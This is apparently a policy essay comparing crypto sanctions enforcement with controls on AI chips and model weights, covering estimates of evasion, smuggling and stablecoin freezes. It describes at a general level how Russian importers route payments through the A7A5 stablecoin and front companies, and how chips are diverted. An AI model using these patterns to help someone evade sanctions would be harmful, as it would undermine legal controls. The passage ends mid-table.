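# What crypto sanctions evasion predicts about enforcing controls on AI chips and model weights

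## What is being controlled, and how to read one case for another

Economic sanctions and export controls are legal tools that governments use to try to keep money, goods and technology away from foreigners they consider dangerous. Sanctions restrict dealings with people, companies and sometimes whole countries, while export controls restrict the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. The United States uses both heavily and has extended them to new areas in the past decade. In 2018 the US Treasury began to list the cryptocurrency addresses of people under sanctions, and in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI).

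Enforcement of crypto sanctions has left an unusually open record because most cryptocurrency transfers stay on public ledgers that anyone can read. Chips and model weights leave no such trail. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model. How much the crypto record can predict about chips and weights depends on how each of them moves and on the legal duties of the people who handle it along the way.

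### A designation follows a person, an export control follows a thing

A sanctions designation is a government's listing of a person, firm or address. The main US list, kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), holds thousands of names as well as ships and aircraft. Americans may not deal with anyone on it, and an American bank or company that holds a listed person's property must freeze, or "block", it. According to OFAC's public guidance, the owner keeps title to frozen property but may not transfer or withdraw any of it without permission. Under OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a bank puts frozen money into a separate interest-bearing account and reports it within ten business days. A company is also blocked, even if it is not listed, when blocked persons together own half of it or more.

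Private firms do most of the work of enforcing sanctions. Banks, exchanges and shipping companies use software to check their customers and transactions against sanctions lists. They have reason to be careful, since OFAC can fine a firm that didn't know it was dealing with a listed person. Foreigners have reason to comply too, because they break American law if they cause an American to break it. The *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) from the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice describes the case of Swedbank's Latvian subsidiary, which agreed to pay $3.4 million after a customer used its online banking from a sanctioned territory to send payments through American banks. OFAC can also impose secondary sanctions, which penalize foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party even where no American takes part. A foreign bank under these sanctions may lose its accounts at American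 banks, which few banks can do without.

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technology may not go to certain places, users or uses without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system for commercial goods with military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it (BIS 2020). BIS classifies AI chips largely by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

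U.S. export controls still apply to an item after it leaves the country, or, as the U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury, and Justice put it, "the law follows the goods". Under U.S. law, an exporter who ships a product to a distributor in the United Arab Emirates for delivery to Iran has exported it to Iran, and both companies may be liable. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain goods made abroad with American software, technology or machines. Chip factories almost everywhere use American machines, so BIS can require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer.

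Sanctions and export controls overlap. OFAC embargoes whole countries, such as Cuba and North Korea, and BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties who may not receive controlled items without a licence. But the two usually have different targets, and people evade them in different ways. A person under sanctions acts under another name, through a new company or a new crypto address, and the enforcer has to work out who is behind a transaction. A chip smuggler can leave the chip unchanged and lie about its destination, so the enforcer has to find out where it ended up.

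### How a payment, a chip and a model travel

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each entry moves tokens from one address to another, and whoever holds the secret key to an address can spend from it without asking a bank. The ledger shows addresses and amounts but not names. A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency such as the dollar or the rouble, and its issuer can often freeze balances. The most important stablecoin in sanctions evasion is USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin.

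Suppose a Russian importer wants microelectronics from a supplier in Hong Kong, but the supplier's bank refuses transfers from Russia because it fears losing its American accounts. *The Shadow Crypto Economy Feeding Russia's War Machine*, a 2026 commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), describes how the importer can still pay. The importer pays roubles at home for A7A5, a rouble stablecoin from a Kyrgyz issuer whose reserves are reportedly held at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank. The importer then swaps the A7A5 for USDT on a connected exchange and pays the supplier in USDT. In a variant, the importer gives roubles to an agent, whose offshore companies pay the supplier in crypto or local currency against an invoice that mentions neither crypto nor Russia.

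Some of these payments pass through New York. In June 2025 American prosecutors charged Iurii Gugnin, a Russian citizen living there, with moving about $530 million through US banks and crypto exchanges. According to the Department of Justice's *Founder of Cryptocurrency Payment Company Charged with Evading Sanctions and Export Controls*, foreign customers, many with money at sanctioned Russian banks, sent Gugnin crypto, mostly USDT. He allegedly turned it into dollars and paid their suppliers from accounts in Manhattan, whiting out Russian names and addresses on the invoices. One of the purchases was an export-controlled server, so if the charges are true, a single deal involved both a forbidden payment and a forbidden good.

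Nobody can stop a transfer on the ledger the way a bank can refuse a wire, as Tom Keatinge and Kinga Redlowska observe in RUSI's *Enhancing the EU Response to Crypto-Enabled Sanctions Circumvention*. But an exchange can refuse a swap, and Tether can freeze USDT.

An AI chip moves slowly and passes through more companies. The American company Nvidia designs the H200, a processor for training and running AI models, and TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan. To make chips of this class, a foundry needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a study for a Washington think tank, identifies the Dutch firm ASML as the only supplier of these machines. Other firms package and test the chip. A server maker builds it into a machine, usually alongside several others, and sells the machine directly or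 through a distributor to a data centre operator. The operator may use the computing power itself or rent it to customers abroad, a practice that an American rule of November 2026 restricts for Chinese companies.

Few companies handle an AI chip before it leaves the server maker, and all of them have a lot to lose by defying BIS. Diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to a forbidden user or country, is easier after that, when a distributor can resell the server or a buyer can turn out to be a front.

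Chips can also enter China legally. In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 exports case by case, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping without giving a reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Beijing had held them up because it wants Chinese firms to depend less on American technology. A government targeted by export controls can therefore turn away chips it is allowed to buy, even when it wants computing power.

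A developer trains a model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months over a vast body of text and other data, while a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights are saved in a file that, even for a large model, may take up only several hundred gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. If the developer keeps the file on its own servers, the model is closed. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, and the weights stay on the servers unless someone steals them. If the developer publishes the file, the model is open-weight, and anyone may download it, copy it, alter it and run it on their own machines.

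DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the weights of its R1 model to everyone in January 2025. Allen and Goldston report that it had trained R1 on Nvidia H800 chips, which entered China lawfully before American rules restricted them in October 2023. Surprise at the model's quality contributed to a 3.1 percent fall in the Nasdaq index in one day. That same month BIS created its first classification for AI model weights, 4E091. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the wider rule that contained the classification, and in November 2026 it removed the classification, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

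### Six questions to put to every case

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a well-known argument for controlling chips before anything else in AI. Large clusters are easy to detect, sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, computing power is measurable, and a few firms dominate production. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to withhold. These properties are useful for comparing chips with software. Money has other important properties, above all that its holders must keep converting it, and the six questions in this section cover both sets.

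1. How few firms supply the thing? A government can inspect and threaten a handful of companies. A party that evaders must pass through, and that an enforcer can make refuse, is a chokepoint.
2. What does a copy cost? If copies cost almost nothing, a single leak can supply everyone. If each unit needs a factory, a leak of a thousand units is a leak of a thousand units.
3. Must the user come back to a supplier? Every return is another chance to refuse, including a chance to correct an earlier mistake.
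4. Who can see the transfer? Enforcers need someone who can observe it and who also knows the parties.
5. Does a state back the evader? A state can lend its banks and decline to prosecute. A7, the payments company behind A7A5, got Russian government funds, and Vladimir Putin attended the opening of its headquarters, according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.
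6. Can a supplier disable the thing afterwards? Where the answer is yes, enforcement can continue after the sale.

| | Crypto | AI chips | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few suppliers? | A few big stablecoin issuers, but many exchanges and brokers | A few designers and foundries; one maker of the key machines | One developer for each model | The developer, then anyone with a copy |
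| Cost of a copy? | Nobody can copy a token, but a new address is free | Very high: a new chip needs a foundry | Almost nothing once the file is out | Almost nothing |
| Must the user come back? | Yes, to turn tokens into ordinary money | Seldom; a chip works for years | Yes, for every request | No |
| Who sees the transfer? | Everyone sees it; few know whose address it is | Seller, shipper and customs, up to the first sale | The developer sees use, but may miss a theft | The download site sees first copies, nobody sees later ones |
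| State backing? | Often: Russia, Iran, North Korea | Partly: China wants computing power but limits American imports | Likely, if anyone steals them | Unnecessary while downloading is legal |
| Can a supplier disable it? | Yes for many stablecoins, no for bitcoin | Not as a rule | Yes, by closing the account; not after a theft | No |

These answers are preliminary, and some will need correcting. Crypto and chips are nearly opposite in where enforcement is strong. With crypto, the enforcer is weak at the start because anyone can create an address. It gets repeated chances later, because a payment is useless until somebody accepts it and evaders must keep returning to exchanges and brokers. With chips, the enforcer is strong when they leave the factory but loses control after the first resale. With model weights, the enforcer's position changes the instant someone publishes or steals the file.

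### What an analogy can carry

Some policymakers make the comparison without this sorting. Mike Kuiken and Randall Schriver, both members of a congressional commission on China, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Washington should run export controls on chips as the Treasury ran financial sanctions after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Treasury built an intelligence office to trace funds, fined banks such as BNP Paribas and HSBC until the industry learned to investigate its customers, and pressured lax countries through the Financial Action Task Force, an international body.

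A serious objection to this comparison is that money, goods and files are different kinds of thing. Dollars are interchangeable, so an evader who loses one payment sends another, whereas a chip is a particular object in a particular building, and a file is still there after someone has taken a copy. The evidence is also limited. It covers one domain over less than a decade, a few governments dominate it, and investigators know best the routes they managed to trace. On this view, the bank fines worked because banks deal with the same customers every day and keep records of it, and a chip distributor that sells a server once is in a very different position.

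That last point is sound, and it shows how to answer the objection, which is to take one feature, here the repeated dealing between bank and customer, and check whether chips share it. The same can be done for each of the six questions because crypto varies. Stablecoins have an issuer who can freeze them, and bitcoin has none. Some exchanges keep servers that police can seize, while some brokers work with cash and couriers. If freezing hurts evaders where an issuer can do it, and the same evaders do well with tokens that nobody can freeze, then the power to disable is probably what matters. That finding would be relevant to a chip with a remote off-switch, even if chips and dollars have little else in common.

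The reply has limits because features occur together (evaders with state backing also tend to have the best brokers), and nobody can vary them one at a time. The crypto record can therefore suggest whether a feature makes evasion easier or harder, but not by how much. The share of illicit payments that gets through can't be used to estimate the share of chips that will.

### Three aims: denial, delay and cost

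Whether a leak means that a control has failed depends on what the control was for. A control can be meant to deny the target something entirely, to keep it from getting enough to matter, to delay it, or to make it pay more, take more risks or settle for something worse.

Governments often talk of denial but achieve delay or added cost. RUSI's commentary on Russia describes added cost, with components becoming more expensive and complicated to buy while procurement continued. The United States has usually aimed for delay in its controls on AI chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in 2023 that the United States was "a couple years ahead of China" and would not let China catch up. Licensed sales of the H200 to China, with a 25 percent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on the way, are consistent with delay or added cost but not with denial of that chip.

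The same leak can look different under each aim. Suppose smugglers bring in a fifth of the chips that a Chinese developer wants, at twice the normal price. Denial has strictly failed, but the developer may train its next model a year late. Controls on weights leave less room for partial success, because a fifth of a model's weights is of little use to anyone, and one complete copy is enough to make all the others. Such controls can delay access until the first complete copy leaks, but after that the main remaining barrier is the expense of the chips needed to run the model.

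## Estimate how much gets through

Nobody observes the full amount that gets past a control. Analytics firms estimate the crypto total by adding up transfers on public ledgers, and researchers estimate the chip total by extrapolating from the smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The estimates run to tens of billions of dollars in crypto and hundreds of thousands of chips, and both depend on assumptions that news reports often leave out.

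### How analytics firms count crypto evasion

Companies such as Chainalysis, which sell tracing software to exchanges and police forces, start with addresses whose owners they can identify from sanctions lists, court cases, police operations and public reporting. They then expand each address into a cluster of all the addresses that the same party appears to control. For example, when a Bitcoin payment draws on several addresses at once, one person usually holds the keys to all of them. The companies then add up the dollar value of everything their clusters received in a year.

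TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) explains how the firm makes one such count. The firm adds coins stolen in hacks to transfers into addresses it has tied to illicit parties on five blockchains. It leaves out addresses it hasn't identified, crime proceeds that began as ordinary money, and the later laundering of criminal revenue. These omissions lower the total, so TRM Labs treats it as a minimum.

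These minimum estimates rise over time, because when a government lists a new party, or investigators tie more addresses to an old one, the firm may add those addresses' receipts to earlier years as well. TRM Labs reports that illicit receipts fell every year from $85.9 billion in 2021 to $64.5 billion in 2024. Part of that decline may be real, but slow identification would produce the same pattern, because analysts have had the least time to identify illicit addresses for the latest years. Chainalysis also raised its 2024 figure significantly within a year, according to TodayOnChain's *Crypto crime topped $150 billion in 2025 as state-backed actors scaled onchain*.

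### The totals for 2025

The two firms published nearly the same overall total for 2025. The Chainalysis figures below come from two crypto news sites, AMBCrypto and crypto.news. A7A5 is the rouble stablecoin that Russian importers use to pay foreign suppliers.

| | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| All illicit receipts | At least $154 billion | $158 billion |
| Rise since 2024 | 162% | Nearly 145% |
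| Received by sanctioned parties | $104 billion | $93 billion |
| Rise since 2024 | 694% | Over 400% |
| Volume through A7A5 | $93.3 billion | $72 billion |
| Sanctioned parties without A7A5 | About $11 billion | About $21 billion |

The last row is a subtraction, and for Chainalysis it assumes that all of the A7A5 volume sits inside the $104 billion.

The two firms' totals differ by less than 3 percent, but their components don't match. Their estimates for A7A5 are $21 billion apart even though both use the same public ledgers, most likely because they disagree about which transfers to exclude as internal. The estimates also depend on how each firm defines its categories. TRM Labs leaves the $39.6 billion received by Huione, a Cambodian conglomerate, out of its sanctions figure because the US Treasury acted against Huione under a money-laundering power instead of a sanctions designation.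 Including it would raise that figure from $93 billion to about $133 billion.

A single token, A7A5, accounts for nearly all of the increase from 2024 to 2025. Chainalysis's 694 percent rise implies that sanctioned parties received about $13 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $11 billion outside A7A5 in 2025. TRM Labs's figures are under $19 billion in 2024 and $21 billion outside A7A5 in 2025. These figures don't show that evasion by other routes stood still, since some users probably moved to A7A5 from older channels, and the 2025 totals will rise as analysts identify more addresses.

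### One billion dollars counted ten times

Suppose a sanctioned exchange holds $1 billion of a rouble stablecoin. It sells the tokens to Russian importers, who swap them back for USDT to pay their suppliers. If the exchange sells the same tokens ten times in a year, its addresses will have received $10 billion, and so will suppliers abroad.

Now suppose a trader deposits the same $1 billion of tokens at the exchange ten times, withdrawing them between deposits, to profit from small price differences or to make the market look busy. The ledger again shows $10 billion received, but no supplier has been paid. Real tokens fall somewhere between these two cases, and volume alone can't show where. TRM Labs tries to filter out transfers that don't change ownership, but acknowledges that its filters are imperfect.

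Even genuine payments aren't all evasion. TRM Labs describes the A7A5 volume as sanctioned activity in a broad sense, including flows aligned with the Russian state. It links at least $39 billion to wallets of A7, the company behind the token, and closely associates those wallets with evasion, so that figure may be a better guide to evasion than the $72 billion in A7A5 volume. The two figures overlap, since together they exceed the $93 billion that all sanctioned parties received.

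A new listing can also raise the total by itself. An exchange that moves $5 billion a year for Russian clients may add nothing to the count until a government lists it. If the listing then drives away half of its business, the exchange adds $2.5 billion to measured evasion even though the sanction has worked. TRM Labs attributes the 2025 increase largely to new listings of big parties and to newly identified addresses of parties already listed.

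Dividing by the size of the market doesn't solve the problem. The dollar value of illicit activity more than doubled, but its share of the volume that TRM Labs could attribute fell from 1.3 to 1.2 percent because the rest of the market grew faster. More speculative trading elsewhere can lower that share without reducing what a Russian importer buys.

### Counting chips without a ledger

Smuggled chips are easier to interpret than token transfers because each chip adds to China's computing power. But no public record shows their arrival, so researchers have to estimate the total from scattered reports.

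Grunewald and Fist (2025) did this for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They described two smuggling routes, put a range on each uncertain quantity, and had a computer repeatedly draw random values from those ranges. The spread of the results gives the range of the estimate.

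Some chips get through via resellers. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers in China openly advertising banned Nvidia chips, and Grunewald and Fist used a range of 38 to 150. Sales per seller were much less certain, and they account for most of the uncertainty in the result. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, or 14,000 for 70 sellers. But reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, so Grunewald and Fist used averages from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. At the top of that range, 70 sellers would sell 840,000 chips a year.

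The other route runs through cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia that buy chips in bulk and pass some of them on. The model allowed for one to ten such fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. In the model, this route had a 20 percent chance of operating alongside the resellers in 2024.

The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. In 2023, the same researchers' median forecast for 2024 was only 12,500 smuggled chips. Their median rose about elevenfold as journalists uncovered larger deals. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 chips, though some listings were probably fake. They warn that their method looks for ways smuggling could succeed and may understate how hard it is.

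### Where the figure of 450,000 comes from

A larger estimate has since appeared in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The interview cites an estimate, without identifying its source, that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

The likely source is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by a research group that collects data on AI. Its median for those two years is 466,000 chips, and Jacob Feldgoise, the expert Tavenner interviewed, mentions models by Epoch AI and CNAS. The other candidate is Aqib Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That number is closer to 450,000, but it measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would perform the same number of 8-bit operations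 per second. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The 466,000 chips come to about 660,000 H100-equivalents, so confusing the units can cause an error of about 40 percent.

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling chain. At the export end, it added up public allegations of diverted chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of that, and courts had yet to rule on most of the allegations. Epoch discounted this total for error and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It guessed that investigators detect about 25 percent of diversion, with anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. No one knows the detection rate for chips, so the guess draws partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

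At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by sales per seller, as the CNAS paper had done. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export end and 700,000 from the Chinese end. The combined median was 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The three estimates share much of their evidence, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. Epoch AI took its 2024 range for sellers from Grunewald and Fist and largely followed them on sales. Zakaria adopted their 2024 median and modelled only 2025. If reporters systematically misjudged how much a typical seller moves, all three totals would be off in the same direction.

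Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 a chip, the price implied by the largest American indictment, the gap would pay for around 100,000 chips, or a fifth of the 466,000. National trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and Malaysia is only one route. The comparison makes very low estimates harder to believe but doesn't show which of the higher ones is right.

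Chip estimates also share a weakness with the crypto totals, because enforcement raises them. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced the largest case. The estimate rose because researchers had new information, not because there were more chips in China.

### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

Expressing the number of smuggled chips as a share also requires an estimate of China's total computing power. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. For running models, the median was 6 percent.

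By the end of 2025 the share had probably grown. Epoch AI's median estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Zakaria's figures give about 16 percent, but his total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about a million that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. Without those, the share is about a quarter. Smuggled chips therefore probably provided between a quarter and a third of the AI computing power inside China, though the share would exceed half at the top of Epoch AI's range.

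Measuring chips in H100-equivalents distorts these shares somewhat because it ignores memory, which matters greatly when a chip runs a finished model. China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with American rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, though Zakaria argues that an H20 may run models better than an H100. Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's repair service, which may limit their use in large clusters.

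### Ledgers, chips and copies

Crypto transfers are on record, but analysts disagree about who made them and why, and identifying more of the parties can narrow that disagreement. With chips, it is clear what to count but the records are missing, so better modelling helps less than inspections, customs data or checks on where chips are running. Feldgoise compares chip smuggling to an iceberg. If half of it is hidden, the real total is twice what investigators see, and if nine-tenths is hidden, it is ten times.

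The two totals also measure different things. A crypto figure is a flow over one year, and a payment is finished once the supplier has the money. A chip figure is closer to a stock, because chips smuggled in 2024 were still adding to China's capacity in 2025. Some of those chips will have broken down, and Zakaria's total doesn't subtract them.

Copies of model weights can hardly be counted. A download site can count requests for an open-weight model, but one person may download it ten times or share one copy with a thousand others. Thefts of closed models may go unnoticed, and counting them would matter little once one complete copy had leaked.

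### Which number to track

The right measure depends on whether the enforcer wants denial, delay or added cost.

| Aim | Crypto | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Purchases that the listed party completes | Controlled chips in the hands of forbidden users | Whether any complete copy is outside the developer's control |
| Delay | Time until a new route carries as much as the one that closed | The target's total usable computing power, compared with what leading models need | Time from the end of training to the first outside copy |
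| Cost | Fees and losses on each payment | Black-market price compared with the legal price, and waiting time | Cost of the chips needed to run the model |

A national total is of little use for judging denial, because a handful of chips at a military laboratory may matter more than 10,000 at an online retailer. Only evidence about particular users can show where the chips went. For goods bought with crypto, customs records and captured equipment are better evidence than blockchain volume because they show whether the goods arrived.

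If controls are meant to delay a country, the effect of smuggling depends on how much it adds to that country's legal imports, domestic production and rented capacity, and on how the total compares with rivals' supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 percent in the United States. Even if smuggled chips made up a third of China's total, which would be a serious leak, the gap with the United States could still be large.

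Price is the most practical measure of the cost that controls add for buyers, because an investigator can collect prices from a few sellers without guessing how many others are hidden. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and took weeks to arrive, which suggests that the controls added little cost for buyers who could find a smuggler. Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A rising premium may mean that smuggling has become harder, that demand has grown, or that the United States has just banned another chip, so an enforcer also has to consider legal supply when interpreting it.

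Crypto brokers' fees would serve the same purpose, but the public totals don't include them. The ledger does show that evaders changed routes. According to TRM Labs, sanctioned parties' flows to and from centralized exchanges fell by nearly 30 percent between 2024 and 2025, while their flows through decentralized services and businesses that don't check identities rose by over 200 percent. Evaders were taking on more risk of theft and fraud, a burden that the $93 billion total doesn't measure.

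## Find who can refuse, freeze or switch off

Enforcement against crypto has worked best at two chokepoints. One is the centralized exchange, a business that swaps crypto for ordinary money or other crypto. In 2025 sanctioned parties accepted more risk of theft and fraud to avoid these exchanges, which suggests that the exchanges had been turning them down. The other is the company that issues a dollar stablecoin, because it can freeze tokens that somebody already holds. Several companies in the chip supply chain can refuse a sale, but none can freeze a chip afterwards, and people who work on chip policy disagree about whether anyone should be able to.

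### Refusal at the exchange

A Russian importer who wants to pay a foreign supplier in crypto must first convert roubles. According to RUSI, Russian crypto exchanges were the main place to do this well before A7A5 appeared. An exchange generally holds its customers' coins, much as a bank holds deposits, so it can refuse an account, block a withdrawal or give its records to the police. Refusing customers rarely ends the trade. After investigators seized the servers of Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions, its successors kept converting roubles, but on a smaller scale and mostly for Russian users.

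Evaders prefer big exchanges even when they have reason to fear them. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) traced $4.05 billion that left addresses later frozen by Tether or Circle, which issues USDC, the second-largest dollar stablecoin. They could identify the type of recipient for only about 12 percent of the money. Within that share, $309 million went to exchanges that follow the rules and $40 million to services that hide the trail or skip identity checks. Some of the unidentified money may have reached such services by a longer route, so the true gap could be smaller.

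The exchanges accepted the $309 million because, in most cases, nobody had yet flagged the addresses it came from, and an exchange can refuse only customers it has some reason to suspect.

### From request to freeze

USDT and USDC exist as balances in smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Every payment is an instruction to the contract to change those balances. Tether and Circle, the issuers, each built a blacklist into their contracts. Once an issuer blacklists an address, the contract rejects any attempt to send its tokens from there, even by the person who holds the secret key. Other coins at the same address can still be moved.

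EMM Legal's guide *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* says police and prosecutors can ask Tether for a freeze during an investigation, often before they have gone to court. Tether works with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries. Since December 2023 it has also had a policy of freezing wallets linked to OFAC designations, and it sometimes freezes wallets based on its own analysis of the ledger.

The issuer then decides whether to freeze the tokens. Tether's terms let it do so whenever it thinks this prudent, according to a Hong Kong *Whitepaper (Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk)* (2026). Circle was much more reluctant. New York prosecutors complained to US senators in January 2026 that Circle would not freeze USDC without a court order, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reported, although getting an order takes far longer than the seconds needed for a transfer. In April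 2026 a crypto investigator known as ZachXBT accused Circle of doing too little in fifteen cases since 2022, involving more than $420 million. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, told critics that the company follows the rule of law and freezes wallets when courts or law enforcement direct it to, Gizmodo reported. Yet Circle was holding back by choice, since its own terms allow it to block addresses at its sole discretion, as CryptoSlate's *Circle's USDC freeze powers face fresh scrutiny after blocked wallets* points out.

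The last stage is the transaction that adds the address to the blacklist. Circle can do this in one step. At Tether, several people must approve it, which protects users against a rogue employee but leaves a gap between the first approval and the freeze. Wu and colleagues found 116 cases in which targets moved money during that gap, for a total of $73.7 million. The median delay was 5.3 hours. After a freeze, Tether can also destroy the tokens and issue new ones, for instance to restore lost funds.

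yyctrader reports in *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement* that the total Tether has frozen passed $4.4 billion in April 2026, when it froze $344 million at two addresses in coordination with OFAC. Almost half of that total involved US authorities. A further $1.57 billion in October brings it to about $6 billion, not subtracting anything Tether has since released. Circle has frozen less. Wu and colleagues count $108 million of USDC frozen on Ethereum up to August 2025, and Circle froze ten times as much in one night in October 2026.

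### The Binance theft of 29 October 2026

That night thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, in the largest crypto theft on record. TRM Labs and Chainalysis attributed it to North Korea. According to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026), the thieves began moving coins just after 4 p.m. in New York. At 4:38 Taylor Monahan, a security researcher outside Binance, noticed and contacted Tether. Tether and Circle started freezing funds less than half an hour later, and by 5:25 their chief executives had announced freezes of more than $2.3 billion. Binance reported on 3 November that about $2.85 billion, or 45 percent of what the thieves took, had been frozen or intercepted.

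Tether froze more than $1.5 billion and Circle froze $1.1 billion, according to Weeks and Kharif (2026) in *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto*. They describe the freezes as unusually fast for both companies, and Circle clearly broke with its practice of waiting for a judge.

The thieves kept more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, according to TRM Labs figures in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can blacklist an address that holds them. The one small exception was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, whose council used its emergency powers to freeze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million, according to Daodu's *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (2026). The thieves also got around the freezes by using decentralized trading services, which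 are programs that no company runs, so some of the ether they kept may have been stablecoins earlier that evening.

This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the crypto record. The same thieves, on the same night, lost about $2.6 billion in tokens that had an issuer and kept $2.4 billion in coins that had none. But the conditions were unusually good for the issuers. A theft has a victim who wants the money back, and in this case nobody had to prove who owned it. When a Russian importer pays a willing supplier in Hong Kong, neither will ask Tether to freeze the payment.

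### Money that leaves before the freeze

Wu and colleagues tried to measure how often targets get their money out before a freeze. They collected every blacklisting of a USDT or USDC address on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025, which gave 2,418 USDT and 341 USDC addresses. They then dropped addresses the issuer later unfroze, addresses Tether froze only to recover lost tokens, shared services such as exchange deposit accounts, and addresses that had never held any of the token. For each of the remaining 1,990 USDT and 123 USDC addresses, they looked up the balance just before the freeze.

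By the time the freeze took effect, 7.3 percent of the USDT addresses and 18.7 percent of the USDC addresses had nothing left to freeze. A further 12.6 and 5.7 percent, respectively, held less than $1,000. So about a fifth of Tether's targets and a quarter of Circle's held little or nothing. The issuers still froze $1.5 billion at the rest.

To see when the money had left, the researchers grouped payments made within 107 seconds of each other into single episodes. They kept the episodes that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the available balance, and sorted them by how long before the freeze they happened.

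| Time before the freeze | Episodes | Money moved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 504 | $181 million |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,331 | $1.63 billion |

The first row covers the last-minute races that give the paper its title. A freeze is an ordinary transaction, and the operators who assemble transactions into blocks choose their order and can be paid for priority. In one case Tether's freeze reached the network 22 minutes before the target's transfer but took effect nearly three hours after it. There were only nine such races in almost eight years, all involving USDT, though they were large, with a median of $3.8 million. Nearly nine-tenths of the money in the table had left more than a day before the freeze.

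The researchers also model the race as a contest. In the simplest version, each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending on priority. If a failed freeze would cost the issuer twice the balance at stake, their equations imply that the issuer spends about half the balance and wins 57 percent of the time. If failure would cost ten times the balance, the issuer wins 79 percent of the time but spends more than one and a half times the balance. Heavier fines would therefore make more freezes succeed, but the issuer's spending would rise steeply. With only nine races as evidence, the model is a prediction about a problem that may grow, and it does little to explain the losses so far.

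The $1.63 billion may not all reflect what Wu and colleagues call strategic migration, in which targets sense danger and move their money early. Some targets surely did this, but a swindler who routinely empties a wallet every week would produce the same pattern, and the study has no comparison group of similar addresses that were never frozen. Only 41 of the 2,113 addresses matched OFAC's sanctions list, and many of the others look like phishing operations. The study does support the narrower conclusion that far more money escapes between suspicion and request, which can take weeks, than in the minutes between request and freeze. Better software at Tether would recover only a little of that money.

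### Where the chip chain narrows and where it widens

Different companies can refuse at each stage of an AI chip's route to its user, and their refusals achieve different things.

| Stage | Companies | What a refusal achieves |
|---|---|---|
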